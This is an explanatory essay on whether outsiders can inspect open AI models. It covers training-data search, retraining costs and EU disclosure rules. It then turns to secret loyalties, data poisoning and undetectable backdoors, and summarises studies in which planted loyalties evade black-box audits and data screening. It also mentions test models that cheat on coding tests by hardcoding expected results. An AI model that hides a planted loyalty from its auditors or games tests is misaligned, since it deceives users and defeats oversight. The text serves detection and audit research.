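With the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, change any part of the input, see how the answer changes and examine the intermediate calculations. They know that nobody has replaced the model, because the file is on their own disk and its hash stays the same. Lazzaroni lacked this kind of access when he tried to reproduce X's feed.

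The data scripts are ordinary source code, and reading them is useful because they contain decisions people made. A filter that removes "toxic" text, for example, may also remove novels, court records or the slang of a minority. Outsiders can run the filter on a sample of such texts and count what it rejects. If they disagree with the developers, they can point to a particular rule or threshold.

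The saved versions let researchers follow how the model changed during training. If Apertus answers a question wrongly, they can ask earlier versions the same question to find roughly when the error appeared. Then they can look at the text the model was learning from during that period.

### Searching the data and tracing answers

An index makes it quick to find a sentence in 15 trillion tokens. One common kind is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, a computer checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry in the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats with the other half. For 15 trillion positions, about 44 such steps are enough.

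The best-known example is OLMoTrace, a tool for OLMo, a family of fully open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute publishes weights, data, code and intermediate versions, much as the Apertus team does, but concentrates on English. OLMoTrace takes an answer from the model, looks for long word-for-word matches in the training data, and displays the documents containing them within seconds. Using it requires no programming.

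Suppose a model outputs the wrong opening year for a bridge, 1931 instead of 1937. A user with a tool that searches the training data may find the wrong year on three travel websites in that data. That is a good clue to the source of the error, and with a closed model, nobody outside the company could have found it.

A match does not prove that those websites caused the error. The same claim may appear elsewhere in wording that an exact search misses, or the model may have wrongly combined two correct facts. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to remove the three pages, retrain the model and ask the same question. They can try this with a small model, but retraining a large one to explain a single answer costs far too much.

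Searches are more conclusive when the question is about the data themselves. Website owners can look for their own pages, and scientists can check whether the training text included the questions from a well-known test. Neither check was possible with X, because the company published only artificial data. People can also search for text planted to change a model's behaviour, but they first need some idea of what to look for.

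### Eighty-five thousand years of reading

In English, a token is about three quarters of a word, so 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take one person about 85,000 years. The true figure for Apertus is somewhat different, because many of its languages use more tokens per word, but it is still far longer than a human lifetime. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would take about 250 years.

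Reviewers can take random samples instead, which work as well for common features as they do for ballots. A sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of German texts to within about three percentage points, however large the collection is.

Samples are much worse at finding rare things. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the collection contains 15 billion documents. If 1,000 of them repeated the same false claim about a company, a team that read a million documents chosen at random would have only a 6 or 7 percent chance of seeing it. At three minutes per document, the reading would take 50,000 hours.

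Election auditors can ignore errors too few to change who won, but nobody knows a comparable threshold for a language model's training data. A few hundred documents on an obscure subject may determine a model's answers about it, because the training data contains little else on the subject.

Developers already use smaller language models to sort and filter training text. A reviewer could likewise use a language model to flag every passage that recommends a particular company. The model could in principle process all the data, though at considerable expense. The result would depend on what the model can detect, and people could still check only a sample of its decisions.

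### Repeating the training

Anyone with the training code, the data and enough computers could train Apertus again and compare the result with the published weights. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the larger model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

A chip that performs 300 trillion calculations a second would need 5.8 million hours. At 2.50 dollars an hour, that would cost about 15 million dollars. The smaller model would cost a little under 2 million. These figures cover one successful run and exclude staff, failed attempts and data preparation. A government or a large university consortium could afford this, but a newspaper or a campaign group could not. Frontier developers use many times more computation.

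A repeat run would probably not produce identical weights either, because the chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding can make the order affect the result. On a computer that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, so each difference is tiny. But each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small differences can grow. Two honest runs may produce models that score about the same on tests but answer some questions differently.

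Engineers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this usually slows training and helps only if the second team has the same kind of chips and the same versions of the underlying software. That setup is harder to arrange than the one needed for a voting program, which an ordinary computer can compile in minutes.

Without identical weights, outsiders cannot check a model by comparing hashes, as they can with a reproducible build. Specialists have to judge whether the difference is small enough to be due to rounding. A developer who had secretly added a few documents could also blame rounding for the difference.

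Outsiders can check part of the training more cheaply by starting from a version saved along the way, training it on the next part of the data and comparing the result with the next saved version. Repeating 1 percent of the larger Apertus run would cost around 150,000 dollars under the same assumptions. The comparison is also stricter over a shorter stretch, because rounding differences have less time to grow. If the developers did not know in advance which stretch would be repeated, they would have a good reason to describe all of them honestly. But the check covers only that stretch, and outsiders still have to trust the saved version they started from.

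### Why developers rarely publish their data

Most companies that release open-weight models don't publish the training data, partly because of commercial rivalry. Developers of frontier models usually withhold the weights as well, partly for fear of theft and misuse. Copyright and privacy law would limit what they could publish even if they wanted to share everything.

Much of the text on the web is under copyright. European copyright law allows people to copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer, unless the owners have reserved that right. This exception does not allow them to publish the copies. A developer may therefore be allowed to train on a newspaper article but not to publish it in a dataset.

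Openness also makes developers easier to challenge. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, was part of a public dataset that many AI researchers used. Its host took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Authors could find out that their books were in Books3 because it was public. A company that had used the same books without naming its sources would have been harder to confront, which gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible.

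The Apertus team tried to avoid the problem by choosing its data differently. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the team used only openly available material and respected robots.txt, the file in which websites can refuse automated collection. The team applied these refusals retroactively, so if a site had refused only recently, the team also removed its pages from older collections.

They also changed the training to make the model less likely to reproduce its sources word for word. The "Goldfish" method leaves a small share of each passage's tokens out of the loss calculation. The model never learns to predict these tokens from that passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this strongly reduces verbatim copying without harming performance on other tasks.

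Personal data are harder to handle. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical histories that people may have posted years ago or never agreed to publish. The Apertus scripts filter out some kinds of personal information, but no filter finds everything. If a person asks for deletion, the developers can remove the text from their own copy of the dataset, but not from copies that others have downloaded. They also cannot easily remove what the model has learned from it. For the first version of Apertus, they offered users a regularly updated filter that removes such data from the model's answers.

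The more thoroughly developers remove private and protected text, the more safely they can publish the rest. But a company that wants the most capable model has an incentive to use licensed archives, private conversations and other material that it could never release. Apertus proves that a large model can be fully open, but it doesn't settle whether a frontier model could be.

Trusted researchers could instead examine the data in a secure room. That would respect copyright and privacy better than publication. But as with the Nedap machines, a few people would see the evidence and everyone else would have to trust their report.

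### What the EU's summary reveals

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Open-source models are not exempt, so the Apertus team published a summary.

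The European Commission provided a form for this in July 2025. Companies have to name the large public datasets they used and describe the smaller ones. They must state whether they licensed material from rights holders, used their customers' data or trained on text generated by other AI models. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected pages from themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list fewer. They must also explain how they respected copyright objections and removed illegal content.

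A newspaper publisher can check the list to see whether a company took a large amount of text from its website. If the site does not appear, the company may still have used it as one of the remaining 90 percent of sites. If somebody copied a novelist's book onto a large file-sharing site, the novelist would find at most the name of that site.

The summary contains very little that would help anyone predict a model's behaviour. Companies report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Apertus falls in that range, as would a model trained on four times as much text. Companies do not have to publish the documents, the filters or how often the model saw each source. Two companies could submit the same summary for models that give opposite answers to the same political question.

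Officials do not compare the summary with the data work by work either. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office should check whether a company has filled in the form, without assessing the copyright status of each work. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026, but outsiders who suspect that a summary is incomplete usually have no data to compare it with. Apertus is an exception, because its developers published the scripts and sources they used to build the dataset.

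This rule does not require X to publish a training-data summary for Phoenix, because Phoenix only ranks posts in X's feed and so is not a general-purpose model.

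## Looking for a secret loyalty in a model's weights and training data

Suppose somebody had rigged Apertus before its release so that it secretly favoured one politician. Outsiders can download its weights and search its training data, which is far better access than they had to X's ranking model or the Nedap machines. Several groups of researchers have tested how much such access helps by putting hidden behaviours into models and letting others look for them. Cryptographers have proved that for some simple kinds of model, no practical test would find such tampering.

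### What a secret loyalty is

A model is secretly loyal if somebody deliberately made it serve a particular person or group without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls the beneficiary the principal. The principal could be a foreign government, an executive of the AI company or another powerful actor.

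Most faults in AI models benefit nobody. A model that invents court rulings, for example, misleads everyone who relies on them. But the vote-stealing program that Gonggrijp's group wrote for the Dutch machines benefited the party that received the votes. A secretly loyal model would skew its advice in a similar way. It would answer most questions normally, favour its principal when something was at stake, and keep each answer plausible. In both cases, one insider could make the change once, and every copy would carry it.

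The Dutch program did one thing under one condition, whereas a model may have some choice over what it does and when. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from May 2026, sorts loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. The narrowest kind is a backdoor, in which a particular phrase makes the model produce a particular output, much like the "magic button" on a voting machine. In the broadest kind, the model looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation and chooses how to do it. *AI Integrity*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, treats a general political slant as the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary tests detect it fairly easily. It describes backdoors as already feasible and says the models of the time were not yet capable of the broadest loyalties, though they might be soon.

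In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had put it there on purpose. But outsiders could not test that explanation because they did not have the model's weights and training data.

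Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation personally loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Thompson's corrupted compiler passed its backdoor to new compilers in the same way. An inspector would therefore also have to ask which models helped build the one under inspection.

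### Questioning a loyal model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) loyal to one unnamed politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. With everyone else, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

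The loyalty was fairly reliable and very selective. At each size, the model showed it in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user wanted to help the politician but was not extreme, and in at most 1 percent where an extreme user supported a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without using the weights. They tried five techniques with prompts written in advance:

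- asking the model directly whom it serves
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue
- writing the first words of a supposedly private notepad
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

The audit was repeated at five levels of knowledge, from an auditor who knows only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knows everything about this loyalty. Each combination of model, technique and level produced 30 answers, for a total of 450 per level across the three model sizes.

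| Level | What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | Left out, since there was nothing left to discover |

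The best single result at level 4 came from simply asking the middle-sized model, which revealed its loyalty in 5 of 30 answers. The prepared-answer and private-notepad techniques found nothing, even at this level.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and a third grades the transcripts. Up to level 4, the grades hardly distinguished the loyal models from untouched ones. At level 5, human readers found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of the conversations. But they also found what looked like loyalty in 70 percent of the conversations with the smallest untouched model, which went along with extreme requests without any loyalty training.

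An auditor who already suspects that a model is loyal to a particular person can deal with such false alarms by repeating the prompts with other people's names. Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-parameter model the same level 5 prompts about five politicians. 18 percent of the answers showed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4 to 8 percent for each of the other four.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the answers for one technique and level came from ten handwritten prompts, and a well-funded auditor would try many thousands. The models were also small by 2026 standards. In January 2026, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which calls itself a rough note, had judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. This can be partly reconciled with the zeros,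 because an auditor has few chances to see a loyalty that acts only in rare conversations, but many chances to see one that acts all the time, which is the kind that worries Forethought most. Forethought also expects audits to become less reliable as models get better at keeping secrets.

The essay from May 2026 offers more hope, because an auditor can work through a list of suspects. It counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as heads of hostile states and of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to the training systems. Lamerton and Roger reply in effect that an auditor has to test each suspect with each possible condition, and they think even a moderately broad search would take too many resources.

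With 25 suspects, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pairing of suspect and condition, an auditor needs 50,000 conversations, which a large AI company could easily automate. With 2,000 suspects, the audit would take four million conversations, which would still be possible. Listing the conditions is harder than listing suspects such as the world's powerful politicians, because nobody can think of every circumstance that might activate a loyalty. It might be an angry user, a question about sanctions or an email from a certain law firm. If the 100 conditions don't include one that activates the loyalty, all 50,000 conversations will look normal.

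### Screening the training data

In the same study, Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They trained further models on datasets with smaller and smaller shares of the planted conversations. They then drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the collection | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted | Planted conversations to expect among 100 |
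|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The third column shows that the top rating was right 71, 60 and 33 percent of the time. It does not show what share of the planted conversations the screening caught, which was between a third and a half if the samples contained about as many as expected.

Lamerton and Roger stress that a single hit is enough to start an investigation, which is true when one in 30 conversations in a collection is planted. The dilution barely weakened the loyalty, which the three models still showed in 55 to 65 percent of suitable conversations. Even an auditor who knew the politician's identity got at most one revealing answer in 30 from any technique.

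These planted conversations were also easy to recognise, because the assistant in them urges people to commit violence. Conversations that taught a model to prefer one company's software would read like ordinary advice. According to the study, an attacker may be able to create training text that looks harmless throughout, which nobody could find by reading.

Planted text can also be far scarcer than in this experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They tested a simple hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,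 those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger collections safer.

The experiment stopped at 260 billion training tokens, so 250 documents may not be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion. If they were enough, reading random samples would be even less useful than in the Apertus example, which assumed 1,000 false documents among 15 billion. Reviewers would have to read about 180 million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the 250.

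Software can scan every document, but it raises false alarms. If a screening model wrongly flagged only one harmless document in 10,000, it would flag 1.5 million of them. Even if it also caught all 250 planted documents, they would make up only one in 6,000 of the flagged documents. Investigators could narrow the search by looking for groups of flagged documents that share an unusual phrase or come from the same source. This would work well if the planted documents were gibberish, but less well if they were polite articles by different invented authors.

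A loyalty is probably harder to plant than a trigger phrase. When Lamerton and Roger planted both in the same model, the loyalty took many times more examples, which leaves more for an inspector to find. Souly and colleagues also found that one of their triggers slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The figure of 250 is therefore a warning about simple backdoors, and nobody has yet established the number for a broad loyalty in a frontier model.

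Data screening also cannot catch text that an insider uses to train the model but keeps out of the official collection. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, so that they can filter the data beforehand and return to it if an audit of the finished model raises suspicion.

### What inspectors found with better access

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The objective was to exploit the mistakes of the second model that developers often use to grade answers during training. If the model had learned that such graders gave higher scores to answers with some feature, it included that feature whether or not it helped the user.

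Three of the four teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the data and studied the model's intermediate calculations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this game and contrasts it with another game from the same year, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

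This is encouraging evidence for deep access, but it comes from one model and four teams, so skill and luck may have played a part. The training data also contained documents that described the behaviour, which a team could find by searching for the right subject. Someone who planted a real loyalty would have good reason not to describe it so plainly.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test that anyone can repeat. They gave each of 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit the behaviour. One of the behaviours is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could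 make ten guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was correct.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts when it used ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent by having a helper model write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. Like conversation, these tools used only the model's inputs and outputs.

The tools that examined the inside of the model did less well. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's intermediate calculations into thousands of "features", each of which tends to become active for a topic people can name. Another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about what another model is computing. These internal tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered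 it by about four percentage points on versions trained more strongly not to confess.

Some tools worked much better on individual versions of the model than they did on average. One version argued against proposed AI laws whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through ordinary conversation. The sparse autoencoder showed features for regulation and for criticism of government, and these hints helped the investigator succeed in 8 attempts. The investigator succeeded in 14 attempts with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with two of the tools that used only prompts.

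Internal evidence also misled the investigator. One tool changed the model's calculations to make its answers more honest, and success fell to 22 percent. The altered models reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. In another case, the sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to programming competitions, since that version of the model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

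Access to the weights may be more useful than these figures suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model when it appeared in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of the same tools. Their investigator also had no access to the training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's game had.

Other features of the test made the task easier than a real inspection. Short, specific training of the kind used here leaves clear traces inside a model, and a behaviour that developed over a whole training run may be harder to detect. The investigator also knew that all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. Because none was free of one, the test does not measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Anyone would need to know that rate before blocking the release of a frontier model on such evidence.

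### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these experiments measure how good today's inspectors are. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked instead whether some tampering would escape even the best possible inspector.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can tell the rigged model from an honest one noticeably better than chance. "Efficient" here means that the program's running time does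 not grow too fast as the problem gets larger.

In one of their results, inspectors can only query the model. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. The model misbehaves only if the application contains a valid signature, which is disguised. Without the key, finding such an application by trial and error is as hard as forging a signature. This method works for any model that sorts inputs into classes, but somebody with the weights might notice the added check.

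Their other main result holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. It covers models that begin with a large set of random numbers that training never changes. The model combines each input with these numbers, and training only determines what it does with the results. A dishonest company can follow the prescribed training exactly but replace the random numbers with ones that look random and contain a pattern only the company knows. To detect the replacement, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

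The Swiss voting system had a similar trapdoor. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that one honest participant is enough to keep them random. An inspector who cannot find a flaw in the finished model may still be able to rule one out by controlling the training. This helps only if the customer can specify the training in advance. A bank can do that for a simple loan model, but users of a frontier model depend on the developer's expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues regard that case as considerably harder.

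The theorem assumes that the mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that the inspector has only realistic computing power. It also applies only to certain types of model, which don't include today's language models. The 2022 proofs for inspectors who have the weights cover networks with a single hidden layer, while a frontier model has many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them.

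*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the result to some networks with many layers. Its backdoor is even better hidden, because unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector notice it. But the first layer must again consist of random numbers that training doesn't change, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Training a language model normally changes the first layer along with the rest. The backdoor lets its owner find two different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. That could help someone get a forbidden picture past a filter, but it would not make a chatbot favour a politician.

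Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that does apply to language models. It relies on scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can understand them, which is still far too slow for practical use. Even the honest models in that work have to contain scrambled programs, so an inspector could reasonably refuse to approve any model that contains one.

### When the inspector can learn the rule

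*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a theorem that favours the inspector. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the answers attached to its training examples, and who cannot set weights or random numbers themselves. The attacker chooses a rule for which inputs activate the backdoor, and the model has to learn that rule from the planted examples. If training can extract the rule from, say, 10,000 examples, an inspector with 10,000 examples of their own can extract it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for the inspector to learn.

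Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the input was a list of sixteen numbers, and the backdoor reacted if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. After 10,000 planted examples, the attackers' models followed the rule on new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the inspectors' models recognised it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When Kaneko used a rule that mixed all sixteen numbers in a secret way, attackers and inspectors both scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

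If an inspector already has plenty of inputs that activate the backdoor, the theorem removes the worst fear about planted documents, that they might install a backdoor only the attacker can ever understand. Before release, however, an inspector usually has no such inputs. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem and points to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and to investigations after an incident.

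In another experiment, Kaneko's inspectors produced their own examples with a program that searches the weights for suspicious strings. This worked when the backdoor required up to eight particular strings at once, though it took more examples. With ten strings it mostly failed. The program was also given the backdoor's output to search for. Someone looking for an unknown loyalty has no fixed output to search for, because the model may favour its principal in different words every time.

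The 2022 theorem does not prove that a secret loyalty in a large language model can be hidden from people who have the weights, and Kaneko's theorem does not give them a way to find one. Kaneko's theorem also does not cover an insider who can edit the weights directly. According to Kaneko, other researchers have already built cryptographic functions into transformers' weights, where an inspector who can see every number may still be unable to work out the trigger.

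### No genuine copy to compare with

A specialist could check the chips of a Dutch voting machine against a genuine copy without understanding the program. No such copy exists for an AI model, because even honest training runs produce different weights, so inspectors have to work out what the weights do. Interpretability research attempts this by studying the model's internal calculations.

Looking inside a model works best when researchers know what they are looking for. Lamerton and Roger cite work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when they see a certain signal. Researchers at Anthropic detected them with a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers a model has computed at some point by a fixed list of numbers, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The probe takes so little computation that it can run on every answer. Researchers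 don't yet know whether it would also catch a model trained to deceive its inspectors. Lamerton and Roger did not try any internal methods on their own loyal models, but they have encouraged others to do so.

Inspectors could look for a secret loyalty inside the model by making the same comparison that worked with prompts. They would give the model the same situation with different names and check whether one name changes its calculations in a way that the others do not. However, every model has different information about different people, so a president will activate more features than a mayor. Inspectors would have to separate the effects of this information from a tendency to act on the president's behalf.

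Inspectors can also compare a model with models from other companies. The essay from May 2026 points out that a principal who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted all the others, so the models can check each other's work. This resembles Wheeler's test for corrupted compilers, but that test compares two files that should be identical, whereas two uncorrupted models will disagree about thousands of things. Inspectors can use a disagreement to decide where to look more closely. The essay adds that the method fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work, which its author thinks is more likely than not.

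The best substitute for a genuine copy may be an earlier version of the same model. In a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator compared a model's internal calculations before and after additional training. It inferred the subject of that training significantly better than investigators who only asked questions. The Apertus developers have published versions saved during training, so anyone can attempt this comparison. An earlier version would serve as the clean copy if somebody had added a loyalty in the last weeks of training. But if the planted documents had been in the text from the start, all the saved versions would have been trained on them, and inspectors would have no clean copy.

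## Testing and audits of frontier models before release

The teams that uncovered a hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had the model's weights and training data. People who examine real frontier models before release rarely get either. No federal law in the United States requires outside testing of a model before release. The European Union (EU) can demand access to a model, but its officials do not approve models in advance, whereas Germany's interior ministry did approve voting machines before they were used.

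### Who tests a new model

The developer's own staff test the model first. They check, for example, whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and whether it would deceive its user. The developer then publishes some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the non-profit AVERI and 47 colleagues, describes how outside evaluators worked as of December 2025. Most had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested the model, what they looked at and what they published. Some system cards did not name the evaluators. A few reviews went further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each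 other's systems.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In a few of these tests, developers let these bodies read the model's written reasoning and internal company documents.

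CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so testers want to know what happens if somebody gets round the refusal.

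On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, and that officials will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Taking part is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence for developing or distributing AI models.

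The public knows little about these tests. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but did not say what was in it, what the tests measure or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

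### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, or when it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company is obeying the law. It may demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention the model's weights, which the experts would need far more than source code, but "technical means and tools" is probably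 broad enough to cover them.

If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. But a company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so an evaluation might not begin until after release.

The Commission has also obtained access by negotiation. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model launched in April with unusual hacking ability, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

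California's law, known as SB 53, is binding too, but mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety procedures. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the risks they assessed and of any part outsiders played, though they do not have to involve outsiders. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

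### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

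By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" for a committee of independent board members to meet by then and review whether the company is keeping to the accord. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

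Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract, even if nobody has yet examined a model. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

| Who examines the model | Access | Is it binding? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
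| The developer's own staff | Everything | Partly, under EU and Californian law | A system card and published safety procedures |
| Outside evaluators | Mostly black-box | No | Whatever the contract allows |
| UK and US institutes | Varies, sometimes with safeguards removed | No | Some findings, but the US tests of hacking ability are classified |
| European Commission | Whatever it demands within its powers | Yes | Possibly only a summary |
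| Auditors under the US accord | Not specified in the December commitments | No | Not specified in the December commitments |

### The case for expert audits

Brundage and his co-authors want something more thorough than any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier AI audit as a review in which independent experts with deep and secure access to confidential information check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards.

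Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing information is not enough, because many details are legitimately secret and only experts can interpret them. They conclude that specialists should check AI models on everyone's behalf. The German Federal Constitutional Court also thought that only specialists could assess technical tests, but it concluded that citizens therefore needed some other way to check an election.

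A company's own experts may be as skilled as outside auditors, but they work to a launch date, and after a year on a model they may stop asking awkward questions. Outside auditors have less reason to hold back, and those who audit several companies can warn one about a mistake found at another. Hospitals and small firms that could never examine a frontier model themselves could also rely on an outside audit.

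Other industries often accepted such checks only after people had died. In the United States, drug makers have needed approval for new medicines since a poisonous one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation leaders, however, supported federal certification in 1926 because they believed people would not fly in large numbers without it.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but supply a riskier version to one large customer, or keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. An auditor who examines only the chatbot could truthfully report that it is safe and still mislead readers about risks elsewhere in the company.

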